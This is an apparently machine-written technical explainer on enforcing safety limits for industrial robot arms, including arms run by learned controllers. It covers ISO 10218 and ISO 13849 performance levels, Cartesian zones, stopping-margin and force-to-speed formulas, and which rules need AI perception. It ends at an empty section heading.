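# Safety limits for robot arms: what can be enforced outside AI, and what needs AI perception

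## Robot arms, learned controllers and safety functions

An industrial robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by powered joints, with a tool such as a gripper or welding torch at the far end. Factories use arms to weld, paint, assemble, pack and feed other machines. An arm strong and fast enough for this work can also break a bone or crush someone against a fixture, so factories supplement its ordinary control system with fences, light barriers, and electronics that stop the arm when it moves too fast or too far. For decades this equipment protected people from machines that repeated a written program. Some arms are now controlled by software trained on data, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do. Engineers therefore have to work out which safety rules a conventional device can enforce whatever the software does, and which depend on a system that recognises people, objects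 or activities.

### How an arm moves

A typical arm has six joints. Each contains an electric motor, a gearbox, a brake that holds the joint when the power is off, and an encoder, a sensor that measures the joint's angle. An electronic drive supplies current to the motor. The robot controller, usually a computer in a cabinet near the arm, calculates the angle each joint should have and compares it with the encoder's reading. The drive then adjusts the current to reduce the difference. This loop runs hundreds or thousands of times a second.

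Joint angles and link lengths together give the position of the tool. For a simple arm with two links of lengths l₁ and l₂, moving in a flat plane with joint angles q₁ and q₂, the tip lies at

x = l₁ cos q₁ + l₂ cos(q₁ + q₂)
y = l₁ sin q₁ + l₂ sin(q₁ + q₂)

An arm with six joints needs longer formulas of the same sort. They locate the tool centre point (TCP), the reference point on the tool whose position and speed the safety equipment monitors. Its speed depends on the arm's posture as well as on how fast the motors turn. If the base joint turns at 90 degrees a second, a tool 1 metre from the axis travels at about 1.6 metres a second. With the arm folded so that the tool is 0.4 metres from the axis, the same rotation moves it at about 0.6 metres a second. The controller can calculate this without a camera, but it needs the right geometry. If a technician fits a longer tool and forgets to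 change the TCP setting, the controller calculates the speed of a point partway along the tool. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for the robot itself, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), has separate clauses on setting the TCP and the payload.

Traditionally, a person writes the arm's sequence of movements. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, stored step-by-step digital commands, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the American National Standards Institute's introduction to the standard of that name. Modern programs branch and correct the arm's movements in response to sensor readings, but people can still read the instructions. The integrator, who builds the arm into a working installation, can run the program slowly, watch the movements and place the fences accordingly.

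A learned controller is software that chooses the robot's movements and has been trained on data or by trial and error. It commonly takes in camera images and joint angles, sometimes with a written instruction, and repeatedly outputs the next small movement, which conventional drives usually still carry out. The integrator no longer has a list of positions to inspect. The output depends on very many trained numerical weights and on the camera image, so an unfamiliar object or a change in the light can lead to a movement that never occurred in testing. A thousand successful trials give an estimate of how often the controller goes wrong under similar conditions, but they don't limit where the arm can go.

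When a learned controller chooses an arm's movements, the motors still need current and the encoders still measure the joint angles. A separate device that reads the joint positions and can stop the drives therefore works the same way whichever software chooses the movements. Most of the discussion of fixed limits below depends on this.

### Safety functions and how far to trust them

A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping the arm when it exceeds a speed limit is a safety function, unlike keeping a weld seam straight. The safety controller is the separate, conventionally programmed and fault-checked hardware and software that carries out safety functions. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) sets general rules for such equipment in all kinds of machinery. It allows the safety-related parts of a control system to be separate from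 the machine's ordinary control or built into it.

DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the hardware as a chain from sensors through logic to the elements that switch the power. It also lists what a designer must specify for each safety function before building it. For a speed limit on an arm, the triggering event would be a calculated TCP speed above the limit, and the required reaction would be a stop. The designer must also specify the maximum time between the two, the operating modes in which the function is active, what happens if the power fails, and the conditions under which the arm may restart. Where a person has to press a reset button, the control system must check for a change in the signal, so that a taped-down button does not count as a reset.

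The usual reaction is a protective stop, an automatic stop that protects people and allows work to resume afterwards. An emergency stop requires a person to press something. With either stop, a moving arm's momentum carries it some distance while it brakes, so Part 1 of the ISO standard includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and stopping distance.

People who work beside a machine come to rely on its safety functions, so a function that has failed unnoticed is itself a hazard. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, based on the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. The rate must be below one failure in ten thousand hours at level a, one in a million hours (about 114 years of continuous running) at level d, and one in ten million hours at level e. A designer estimates the risk, derives the required level from it,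 and then has to show that the equipment reaches that level.

Designers can rarely reach the upper levels with good components alone, so they add redundancy and fault checking. If a single encoder measures a joint's angle and it sticks, the safety controller reads the joint as stationary while the arm swings. With two independent measurements of the same joint, the controller can compare them and stop the arm when they disagree. ISO 13849-1 sorts such designs into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Category 2 has one working channel plus regular tests. According to DGUV, the tests must catch at least 60% of dangerous failures in each part of the channel. They must also run at least 100 times as often as the machine calls on the safety function, unless the test takes place at the moment of the call and still prevents the hazard. A function that trips once an hour would therefore need a test at least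 every 36 seconds. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the function. Category 4 also requires that about 99% of dangerous failures be detected and that the function keep working even if undetected faults build up.

Two channels help only to the extent that they fail independently. A flooded cabinet or a surge on a shared power supply can disable both, and ISO 13849-1 requires measures against these common cause failures. It also requires a disciplined design process, since duplicate hardware gives no protection against a mistake in the specification. If someone enters a boundary half a metre too far out, both channels will enforce the wrong boundary. A performance level grades how reliably the equipment does what its designer specified, while the risk assessment must determine whether that specification protects people.

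### ISO 10218 and the end of the "collaborative robot"

ISO 10218 is the standard specific to industrial arms. In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both its parts, replacing those from 2011. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says the revision took nearly eight years. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, which in law is partly completed machinery. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation: the arm with its tool, workpieces, task program and surrounding equipment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that the duties in Part 2 apply to whoever does the integration, so a factory that buys an arm and puts the installation together itself has to meet them. This presumably includes a factory that connects its own learned controller.

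Both parts assume a workplace with adult workers and no public access. Part 2 does not cover household, medical or service robots, or hazards from the travel of a mobile platform that carries an arm.

Most of the requirements for arms that share space with people came after the 2011 editions, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. The 2025 revision incorporated that specification and put most of its requirements in Part 2. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because, it explains, only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. According to the new definitions, as quoted by the industrial controls maker IDEC, a collaborative application contains at least one collaborative task, which is a portion of the robot's sequence during which the operator and the robot application are inside the same safeguarded space.

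The change matters in practice because a buyer who takes "collaborative" as a property of the arm may skip the assessment of the tool and the workpiece, where much of the danger lies. A light, slow arm with rounded edges is fairly harmless on its own but dangerous with a knife attached. ISO makes a similar point about loads, contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

ISO 10218 provides three ways for people and moving robot arms to share a space. Under hand-guided control, an operator leads the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) keeps the moving robot far enough from people that it can stop before contact. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. The safety functions behind these methods may be built into the robot, built into a separate protective device, or split between the two.

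The revision also changed how ISO assigns performance levels. The old editions demanded PL d with a Category 3 design almost across the board. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a technical article whose author sits on ISO's robotics committee, Part 2 now lists nearly every conceivable safety function of an installation and gives each a default level. Some of the defaults are these:

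| Safety function | Default performance level |
|---|---|
| Protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm per second | d |
| Emergency stop | c |

A lower grade makes sense for the emergency stop because it is a back-up that works only if someone reaches the button. Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing the list as informative, meaning guidance only, but ISO marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, which makes it part of the requirements. Part 1 also divides robots into classes. Class I robots have low mass, force and speed, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. Most industrial arms are in Class II and must meet the stricter requirements.

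ISO standards are voluntary, but in Europe they carry legal weight. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), which took effect on 7 September 2026, listed both parts under the Machinery Directive. A machine built to them is therefore presumed to meet whichever of the directive's safety requirements they cover. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the European Commission's list lapses the same day.

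### What has to be measured

To decide whether a rule needs AI, it helps to ask what a device would have to measure to detect that the robot is breaking it. The performance level and the type of collaboration do not settle the question.

Some safety rules can be checked using only the robot's own state. For example, checking the rule "The TCP must not exceed 250 millimetres a second" requires only the encoder readings and the arm's geometry. Darkness or people in the room don't affect the measurement.

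Other rules depend on whether anything occupies a space. Enforcing "Stop if anything enters the marked floor area around the arm" requires a sensor that monitors the arm's surroundings, such as a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. This is presence detection, which senses that something occupies a space without having to identify it as, for example, a leg or a cardboard box.

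A semantic rule is one whose application depends on what objects are or what people are doing. An example is "Never carry an open container of hot liquid over a person." To apply it, a system must establish that the object in the gripper is an open container, that the liquid in it is hot, and that the shape underneath is a person. This requires recognition, which means deciding what a sensed thing is.

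Many rules need several measurements at once. SSM, for example, uses both the arm's own speed and the position of whatever is approaching. The position measurement requires sensing outside the arm and is the more demanding of the two, so it determines what equipment SSM needs.

Whether a safety rule needs AI perception also depends on its wording. "Stop when a person comes within a metre" seems to require recognition. "Stop when anything comes within a metre" protects the same person and can be enforced by a scanner, but the robot will also stop for trolleys, pallets and dropped packaging. The common claim that a robot needs AI to avoid people therefore confuses protecting people with not stopping for everything else. Even the rule about hot liquid could be replaced with a cruder one that keeps the arm from passing over any space where the sensors detect something. This would prevent a good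 deal of harmless work, and substitutes of this kind may entirely prevent tasks in which the arm has to approach a person, such as handing a part to a worker.

### Outside the controller, and without AI

A safety check can run outside a learned controller and still use AI, or run inside the controller without using AI. People often treat "outside the controller" and "without AI" as one property when they discuss safety limits for learned controllers.

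A person detector can be separate from the learned controller and still be AI. For example, a neural network trained to find people in camera images might run on its own computer, with its own camera, and be connected to a safety controller that can stop the arm. If the learned controller swings the arm towards a worker, the detector can still trigger a protective stop, because the learned controller cannot overrule it. But the detector can miss a worker who is crouching behind a trolley, even when every component is working correctly. A second copy of the same network would probably miss the same worker in the same image, so plain duplication helps little here, although it helps a great deal with encoders. DGUV reports that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI, so the standard offers no ready way to grade such a detector.

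The reverse case is a few lines of non-AI code that reduce any speed command above a limit, running on the same computer as the learned controller. An engineer can read the code in a minute. But if that computer freezes or a fault corrupts its memory, the code can fail together with the software it was supposed to restrain. ISO 13849-1 does not forbid building safety functions into the machine's main control, but the parts that perform them must then reach the required performance level, which is hard to achieve on an ordinary computer running a neural network.

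A laser scanner wired to a safety controller has both properties, while a learned controller that has only been trained to keep away from people has neither. Installations can also fall in between. For example, a person detector may be separate software but use images from the learned controller's camera, so a smear on the lens can block the view of both.

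## Limits on where the arm may go

An arm can usually reach further than its job requires. A walkway, a wall or another machine may lie within that reach, and a learned controller could send the arm towards any of them. A position limit can prevent this using only the joint angles and the arm's geometry.

Axelent's *Robot safety*, a chapter in a fence manufacturer's handbook, distinguishes the arm's maximum space, everything it can reach, from the smaller limited space where the integrator wants it to work. The fence stands outside the limited space to keep people out. Axelent argues that it should not normally hold the robot in as well, because a large arm at full speed will deform even a strong fence and people can put their fingers through the mesh. The arm therefore needs its own limits to keep it inside the limited space. The handbook calls for a gap of at least 120 to 200 mm between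 that space and the outside of the fence.

### Mechanical stops, joint ranges and zones

A mechanical stop is a block or pin that prevents a joint from turning past a certain angle. It works without power or software. According to Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* (2025), the integrator doesn't have to allow for stopping distance, because the arm cannot travel past the block. But a technician has to move the block by hand when the layout changes, and each block limits only one joint.

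A joint-range limit does the job of a mechanical stop in software. The safety controller stops the arm if the measured angle of any joint falls outside its lower and upper bounds. Manufacturers differ on whether this can replace a mechanical stop. Epson says that robot safety standards do not let its software limit replace a single-axis mechanical stop. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the manual for that company's safety controller, describes joint ranges as an alternative to mechanical stops. Hyundai Robotics' *Axis limiting devices* states that the company's collaborative robot does not support mechanical stops.

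Joint limits are a clumsy way to keep an arm from hitting a flat wall. Suppose the two-link arm described earlier has links of 0.5 metres each and stands 0.8 metres from a wall. The distance from its base to its tip is cos(q₂/2) metres, where q₂ is the elbow angle and zero means a straight arm. If the base joint can turn freely, the joint limits must keep the elbow bent at least about 74 degrees, even when the arm points away from the wall.

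A Cartesian zone avoids this waste because the integrator defines its boundary in the x, y and z coordinates of the room. The arm must remain inside a stay-in zone. Doosan Robotics' *Space Limit and Settings of Zones* describes the outermost such limit as a virtual fence. A keep-out zone surrounds something the arm must avoid, such as a pillar or a neighbouring machine.

If the safety controller checks only the TCP, the elbow can pass through a keep-out zone while the tool stays outside. Doosan Robotics lets the integrator choose whether the controller checks the TCP or the whole shape of the robot and tool. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Function Manual for Collaborative Robot* describes a function that represents the tool and the elbow as spheres and keeps them inside or outside a set space.

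A laser or spray gun can be in a permitted place and still point at a walkway, so a tool-orientation limit sets an allowed direction and a tolerance. If u and n are unit vectors along the tool and the allowed direction, the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = u · n, and the arm must stop when θ exceeds the tolerance. ABB checks two perpendicular axes of the tool, which also detects whether the tool has twisted around its own length. Both position and orientation limits use only the joint angles and the stored geometry.

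### How a safety controller checks a zone

The check begins at the motors. On ABB's arms, each motor has a resolver, a rotary sensor that produces sine and cosine signals. Their squares should add up to about 1, so a sum far from 1 reveals a damaged sensor or cable. A resolver measures the angle within a single turn, but the motor is geared to turn many times for each turn of the joint, so counters record the whole turns. If the counters might be wrong, for example because the arm was moving when the power failed, someone has to move the arm to a stored reference position and confirm that the calculated joint angles match. Until then, the arm can move only in manual mode at reduced speed.

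The safety controller next compares each motor's position, as measured by the resolver, with the position the robot's main computer commanded. The arm always lags slightly behind its commanded position, so the controller allows a small difference. If the difference is larger, the controller stops the arm, because a drive, sensor or gearbox may have failed or something may be pushing against the arm.

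Comparing the ordered and measured positions can't detect a bad order. If a learned controller orders the arm across a boundary and the drives carry out the order, the two positions match. The zone check has to catch this error. In ABB's safety controller, two processors do the zone calculation in parallel for redundancy. FANUC America's *Controls Integration* describes a similar setup that uses redundant processors and needs no external sensors.

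The processors calculate the positions of the tool and the links from the joint angles, using the kind of formula given earlier for the two-link arm. A few simple shapes that enclose the arm can stand in for its exact outline. ABB lets the integrator surround a tool with up to four spheres, capsules or rounded boxes and put another shape around the upper arm. Epson places spheres around joints 2, 3, 5 and 6 of its six-joint arms.

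Checking a sphere against a wall takes one line of arithmetic. If the sphere's centre is at x, its radius is r and the wall is at x = w, the arm is within its limit as long as

x + r ≤ w

If the sphere's centre is at 0.72 metres and its radius is 0.10 metres, it extends to 0.82 metres, so it violates a boundary at 0.80 metres even though its centre is still inside. For a box, the safety controller repeats the test for each of the six faces.

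When a test fails, ABB's safety controller orders a stop within 4 milliseconds. The integrator chooses the type of stop. In a category 0 stop, the system cuts the power at once and applies the brakes, and the arm leaves its planned path as it slows down. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its planned path, and the system cuts their power afterwards. Faults in the safety equipment also trigger a stop. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* treats a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit the same way as a violated limit.

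### Why the shapes stay simple

Brooks Automation, which makes the PreciseFlex robots, lets integrators set up keep-out and stay-within zones as boxes, cylinders or spheres, rotated in any direction. If the tool center point (TCP) enters a keep-out zone or leaves a stay-within zone, the system cuts the motor power. Brooks classes these zones as uncertified because they lack the redundant logic that Category 3 requires.

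Its certified zones only limit the TCP's downward or horizontal speed within a rectangular box that cannot be rotated. Brooks explains that this restriction on shape makes it possible to meet the requirement for redundant computation, and describes the zones' Category 3 certification as still in progress.

Checking a rotated box takes more arithmetic than checking an unrotated one. To test whether a point is inside an unrotated box, a processor compares x, y and z with two bounds each. For a rotated box, it must first convert the point to the box's own axes, which takes three subtractions and generally nine multiplications. Two channels then have to do the longer calculation and get matching results, and somebody has to verify the code.

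This takes little computation on a modern processor, so Brooks's restriction does not apply generally. ABB's safety controller, which meets PL d, accepts zones whose floor plan has extra corners. But ABB warns that many zones, or complex ones, can overload the processor, and recommends fewer, simpler zones. A learned model of the arm's surroundings would be far harder to duplicate and verify than any of these shapes.

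### The stopping margin

ABB points out that its arms begin to brake only after they cross the boundary. The arm therefore always stops beyond it, so the integrator has to set the boundary some distance before the wall or walkway.

Suppose the tool is moving at speed v when it crosses. During the reaction time t, nothing slows it down, so it travels a distance vt. It then decelerates at a constant rate a. Stopping takes a time v/a at an average speed of v/2, which adds a distance v²/(2a). The total stopping margin is

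d = vt + v²/(2a)

An arm moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.02 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, travels 0.03 metres before it starts braking and 0.225 metres while it brakes. The boundary therefore has to be about 0.26 metres from the wall. If the safety controller monitors only the tool centre point (TCP) and the gripper extends 0.10 metres beyond it, the distance has to be about 0.36 metres. If the controller's model already includes the gripper's full shape, the integrator needn't add the extra length.

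Most of the stopping distance comes from braking, and braking distance grows with the square of the speed. In this example, cutting the reaction time from 20 milliseconds to 4 would reduce the margin by only 0.024 metres, whereas halving the speed would reduce it to about 0.07 metres. At 3 metres per second, the margin would be 0.96 metres, which is more than many workplaces have room for.

A real arm does not brake at a constant rate. Its deceleration depends on its posture, its load and the type of stop, so the integrator should use the manufacturer's measured stopping distances and treat the formula as an estimate.

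Epson requires integrators to use the robot's maximum speed in the calculation unless a monitored speed limit is active. The same approach works for a learned controller, which might approach the boundary at any speed the arm can reach.

The arm may also still be accelerating when it crosses the limit, which ABB warns about. If the arm in the example accelerates at 5 metres per second squared throughout the reaction time, it reaches 1.6 metres per second before braking and needs about 0.29 metres to stop.

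Instead of waiting for a violation, a safety controller can slow the arm as it approaches. Rearranging the formula for the margin gives v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0, and the positive solution is the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within a distance d:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With the same reaction time and deceleration, the arm may move at up to about 0.9 metres per second when it is 0.10 metres from the boundary, and up to 0.23 metres per second when it is 0.01 metres away. Barrier functions extend this idea to a learned controller's commands.

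Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes a system that slows or stops the arm in advance so that it does not exceed a joint limit or cross a safety plane, which is a flat boundary in space. The integrator therefore does not have to add a stopping distance for the joint limits, but the planes still have a tolerance of 40 mm. Universal Robots also acknowledges that if an external signal switches a plane on while the arm is close to it and moving towards it, the arm will pass through the plane before it stops.

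ABB has an assistant that plans slower movements near zones, but stresses that it is not a safety function. The assistant does not account for corrections that reach the arm at a lower level, so ABB expects more zone violations with Externally Guided Motion, an interface that lets an outside computer steer the arm. A learned controller that used this interface would presumably cause more stops too, although the zone check would still work.

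### Wrong tools, loads and boundaries

Universal Robots states that each of its safety functions has a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 per ten million hours. Like a performance level, this rate does not cover errors in the dimensions an integrator enters.

The tool is a likely source of error because factories change tools often. Epson warns that the TCP offset in its safety software, which the speed monitoring uses, is not linked to the tool settings in the robot program. ABB tells integrators to check that the tool in the safety configuration matches the one in the program. Suppose a technician replaces a 0.20-metre gripper with a 0.35-metre one and updates only the program. The arm will pick up parts accurately, so nobody has reason to suspect a mistake, but the fingers can extend 0.15 metres past the boundary before the safety controller reacts. On Universal Robots' *Tool Position Restriction*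 screen, the integrator enters the positions and radii of up to two spheres around the tool. The safety functions for tool speed, tool force and stopping distance use the same positions, so one wrong entry can affect all of them.

An object in the gripper causes the same problem. If a learned controller picks up a metre-long rod instead of a small box, the joint readings do not show that the rod extends past the boundary. The integrator can enlarge the tool shape to include the largest permitted workpiece, but this reduces the working space, and something still has to prevent the arm from picking up anything larger.

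An unexpectedly heavy object lengthens the stopping distance. If the extra weight reduces the deceleration in the example from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the arm needs 0.31 metres to stop, about 6 centimetres more. The load also affects the comparison of ordered and measured positions, because ABB's safety controller uses the payload setting to calculate how much lag to accept. ABB offers a function that checks the payload on its CRB 15000 arm, mainly to make force monitoring more accurate. It recognises up to eight loads that the integrator has entered beforehand, and does not detect a change of load outside designated areas. It therefore suits an arm that handles a fixed set of parts better than one that a learned controller may direct to pick up whatever is in front of it.

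When an arm grinds a surface or changes a tool, contact pushes it away from its ordered position. ABB lets the integrator accept a larger difference between the ordered and actual positions in a defined area so that the arm does not keep stopping. The company warns that people must not enter that area, even when another function is checking that the arm is standing still.

A zone can also be in the wrong place because the robot's base has moved. The safety controller calculates positions from the base, and the encoders can't detect when the base shifts. If a forklift pushes the base 10 centimetres sideways, every boundary moves by 10 centimetres. If the base turns by 2 degrees, a boundary 1.5 metres away moves by about 5 centimetres.

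When an arm's base moves along a track or gantry or turns on a turntable, the safety controller also needs the position of that external axis. ABB supports zones for arms on its own tracks, but arms on gantries or rotating bases can use only the joint-by-joint functions. According to Machine Design, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to explain how integrators can apply axis limits to external axes and speed limits to an arm whose base is moving.

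Finally, the integrator may draw a zone badly or fail to activate it. ABB warns that a very thin zone is risky because a fast arm can cut through one of its corners without triggering a reaction. In *Activating Safemove Safe Zone*, a thread on a user forum for ABB's software, PetrB had drawn a zone, loaded it, and marked the configuration as validated and locked. He could still drive the robot out of the zone without a stop because he had not attached a position-monitoring function to it.

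A proper test would have exposed this. ABB instructs integrators to drive the arm across at least two points on each side of a zone, including the top and bottom, and to confirm that it stops each time. They should also approach at the highest permitted speed to see whether the margin is large enough. Afterwards, a checksum, which is a code calculated from the settings, shows whether anyone has changed them. It doesn't detect a new gripper or a base that has shifted, so ABB tells the person responsible for safety to consider repeating the tests after any change to the tool, the robot or its surroundings. Operating modes also need checking, because position monitoring on Epson's robots is always off in teaching mode, although a speed limit of 250 mm per second still applies.

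### Who is inside the zone

A stay-in zone confines only the robot, even if the zone, the tool model and the margin are all correct. A worker who climbs over the fence and stands in the zone does not affect the joint measurements until the arm makes contact, so the safety controller will let the arm swing through that spot at whatever speed its other limits permit. ABB therefore describes its safety functions as one component of a complete system, which normally includes equipment such as light barriers to detect where the operator is.

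A position limit does not make the end effector (the gripper or other device at the end of the arm) safe. Universal Robots states that its safety system does not protect the end effector. A gripper can crush a finger while the arm is motionless in a permitted position.

Position limits make it easier to protect people with fences and scanners. An arm with a 2-metre reach that can turn in a full circle covers about 12.6 square metres of floor. Limiting it to a quarter of the circle reduces this to about 3.1 square metres, plus the stopping margin. The integrator can then put the fence or the scanner's detection area much closer to the arm, and a walkway on the far side can stay open while the arm works.

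## Limits on speed and contact force

When an arm hits someone inside its permitted zone, the injury depends on the arm's speed, its weight and how hard it keeps pressing. A safety controller can limit speed and force using measurements from inside the arm, but it cannot determine what the limits should be, because they depend on which part of the body the arm hits and whether that part can move away.

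### Monitoring speed

The safety controller calculates the TCP's speed from the joint angles and how quickly they change. For the two-link arm described earlier, with joints turning at ω₁ and ω₂, the two components of the speed are

vx = −l₁ω₁ sin q₁ − l₂(ω₁ + ω₂) sin(q₁ + q₂)
vy = l₁ω₁ cos q₁ + l₂(ω₁ + ω₂) cos(q₁ + q₂)

and the TCP's speed is √(vx² + vy²). The coefficients that convert joint speeds into tool speed form a matrix, the Jacobian, which also appears in calculations of contact force.

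A robot arm's elbow can move much faster than its tool. Suppose both links are 0.5 metres long, the elbow is bent 10 degrees from straight, and the arm pulls its tip straight back towards the base at 0.25 metres per second. The elbow then swings sideways at about 1.4 metres per second. Some safety controllers therefore monitor the elbow as well. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) tested a UR10e arm from Universal Robots with separate limits of 0.75 metres per second for the tool and the elbow. The end of a long workpiece can also move faster than the tool centre point (TCP). If the wrist turns at 180 degrees per second around a stationary TCP, the end of a rod half a metre away moves at about 1.6 metres per second.

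Like a zone check, a speed monitor reacts only after the arm has exceeded the limit. With the reaction time and acceleration used earlier, the arm gains 0.1 metres per second before it starts to brake. An integrator who must keep the arm below 0.58 metres per second should therefore set the limit at 0.48.

### What the 250 mm/s limit applies to

Technicians often program an arm from inside its working space, using a portable control unit called a teach pendant. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that they can activate the wrong function and get hurt. For this work, the arm runs in a manual reduced-speed mode, in which it may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, so the technician has more time to react. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft of the new edition, a safety function must monitor the speed in this mode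 on all but the weakest class of robots.

Many people mistake 250 mm/s for a general limit on collaborative work. The mistake is easy to make because Part 2 of ISO 10218 also requires a reduced-speed safety function for the finished installation. In *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on Universal Robots' user forum, someone quotes the clause as saying that "the speed of accessible moving parts shall be no greater than 250mm/s" and asks whether an unfenced arm may ever go faster. The reply is that the clause defines reduced speed, so it applies only when an integrator relies on reduced speed to control a risk. Another user reports running unfenced arms at 650 to 700 mm/s after a safety engineer measured the collision forces.

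Forum posts have no authority, but the standard's layout supports this reading, because ISO covers speed monitoring and PFL in separate clauses and PFL has its own contact limits. A customer can still require 250 mm/s by contract. In *Setting safety speed*, another thread on the forum, one user points out that no standard requires this limit, and another replies that he had to agree to it before testing a robot in a customer's car factory.

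### Limits for each part of the body

Part 2 makes the PFL requirements mandatory, but the table of permitted forces and pressures is in an annex that serves only as guidance, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes. An integrator can presumably use other figures if there is good evidence for them.

The limits depend on the type of contact. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps a body part against something and keeps pressing. In transient contact, the arm strikes a body part that can recoil, and the force lasts less than half a second.

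Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the limits mainly to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. The quasi-static limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from this work and from earlier German recommendations. The limits for transient contact are at least twice as high and rest on other biomechanical evidence, because the Mainz study did not include sudden blows.

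Using pain as the criterion assumes that pain begins before even a mild injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, which reports their tests on 90 Korean men. The point at which pain starts also varies widely between people and between experiments. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 29 body parts of 40 men, in which the average force at the start of pain ranged from about 24 to 107 newtons (N), depending on the body part. Even the highest of these averages is below the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 permits for a trapped hand.

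*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a study of 37 people, attributes such disagreements to differences in contact conditions between experiments. The lower figures therefore don't prove that ISO's limits are too high, but contact within those limits may well hurt some workers. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, based on 112 people, gives a way to calculate the limit for any chosen share of a workforce instead of using one figure for everyone.

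The 2025 edition of Part 1 also uses the Mainz data to define Class I, its weakest class of robots. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), the moving parts of a Class I arm weigh at most 10 kg, its tool centre point (TCP) cannot exceed 250 mm/s, and it cannot press with more than 50 N. Over the smallest contact area in the test, 0.5 cm², 50 N is a pressure of 100 N/cm². Both the force and the pressure are below the pain threshold at every point on the body that the Mainz researchers tested.

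The three Class I criteria describe what the arm can physically do with no safety function limiting it, so no command from a learned controller could make the arm exceed them. ISO therefore accepts PL b for these arms' safety functions, although a dangerous tool may require a higher level. Ferraro and colleagues point out that if an integrator connects a PL b robot stop in series with a PL c gripper stop and knows only their performance levels, the combination counts as PL b at most.

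### From a force limit to a speed limit

A force limit is hard to use directly because the force appears only once the arm has hit someone. ISO/TS 15066 therefore includes a formula for converting force limits into speed limits. The formula treats the arm and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the soft tissue.

Suppose an arm of effective mass m_R hits a body part of mass m_H at a relative speed v. At the moment of greatest compression, the two move together at m_R v/(m_R + m_H). By then they have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where

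1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores energy F²/(2k). If all the lost energy goes into the spring, the two expressions are equal, and the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F is

v = F/√(μk)

For the effective mass of the arm, ISO/TS 15066 takes half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a load of 2 kg thus has an effective mass of 12 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the constants for the human body. Some of them are below, with the speeds they imply for this arm when the body part can recoil:

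| Body region | Quasi-static limit (N) | Transient limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 | 0.74 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.33 |

For the hand, 1/μ = 1/0.6 + 1/12, so μ is about 0.57 kg. With a stiffness of 75,000 N per metre, v = 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second. For the chest, μ is about 9.2 kg and v = 280/√(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres per second. The chest has a lower speed limit, even though it is softer and has the same force limit, because it stays in place and absorbs much more of the arm's energy than a light hand, which gets knocked aside. The calculation uses whole-body mass for the lower leg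 because a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

If the arm traps the hand against a table, the hand behaves like an immovable mass, so the effective mass μ rises to the arm's full 12 kg. The force limit falls to 140 N, and the highest allowed speed drops to about 0.15 metres per second. At the reduced-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, the model gives a force of 237 N. A technician's hand caught under a tool during programming could therefore suffer a force well above 140 N even with the arm moving within the reduced-speed limit.

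The safety controller can enforce any of these speeds using the encoders alone, but it cannot detect what the arm is about to hit. This works without perception only because the risk assessment has already determined which body parts the arm could hit and whether it could trap them. If the chest is among them, the whole task has to run at the speed limit for the chest, even when only a hand is nearby. Raising the speed when only a hand is in reach would require a system that recognises body parts. A worker who bends down to pick up a dropped screw may also put his face in a space where the assessment allowed only for hands.

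A learned controller makes the assessment harder because the integrator has no list of movements to inspect, and so must assume that contact can happen anywhere in the permitted zone and from any direction. The integrator then has to either accept the speed limit that the worst case requires or shrink the zone until the worst case is less severe.

### Measuring and estimating the force

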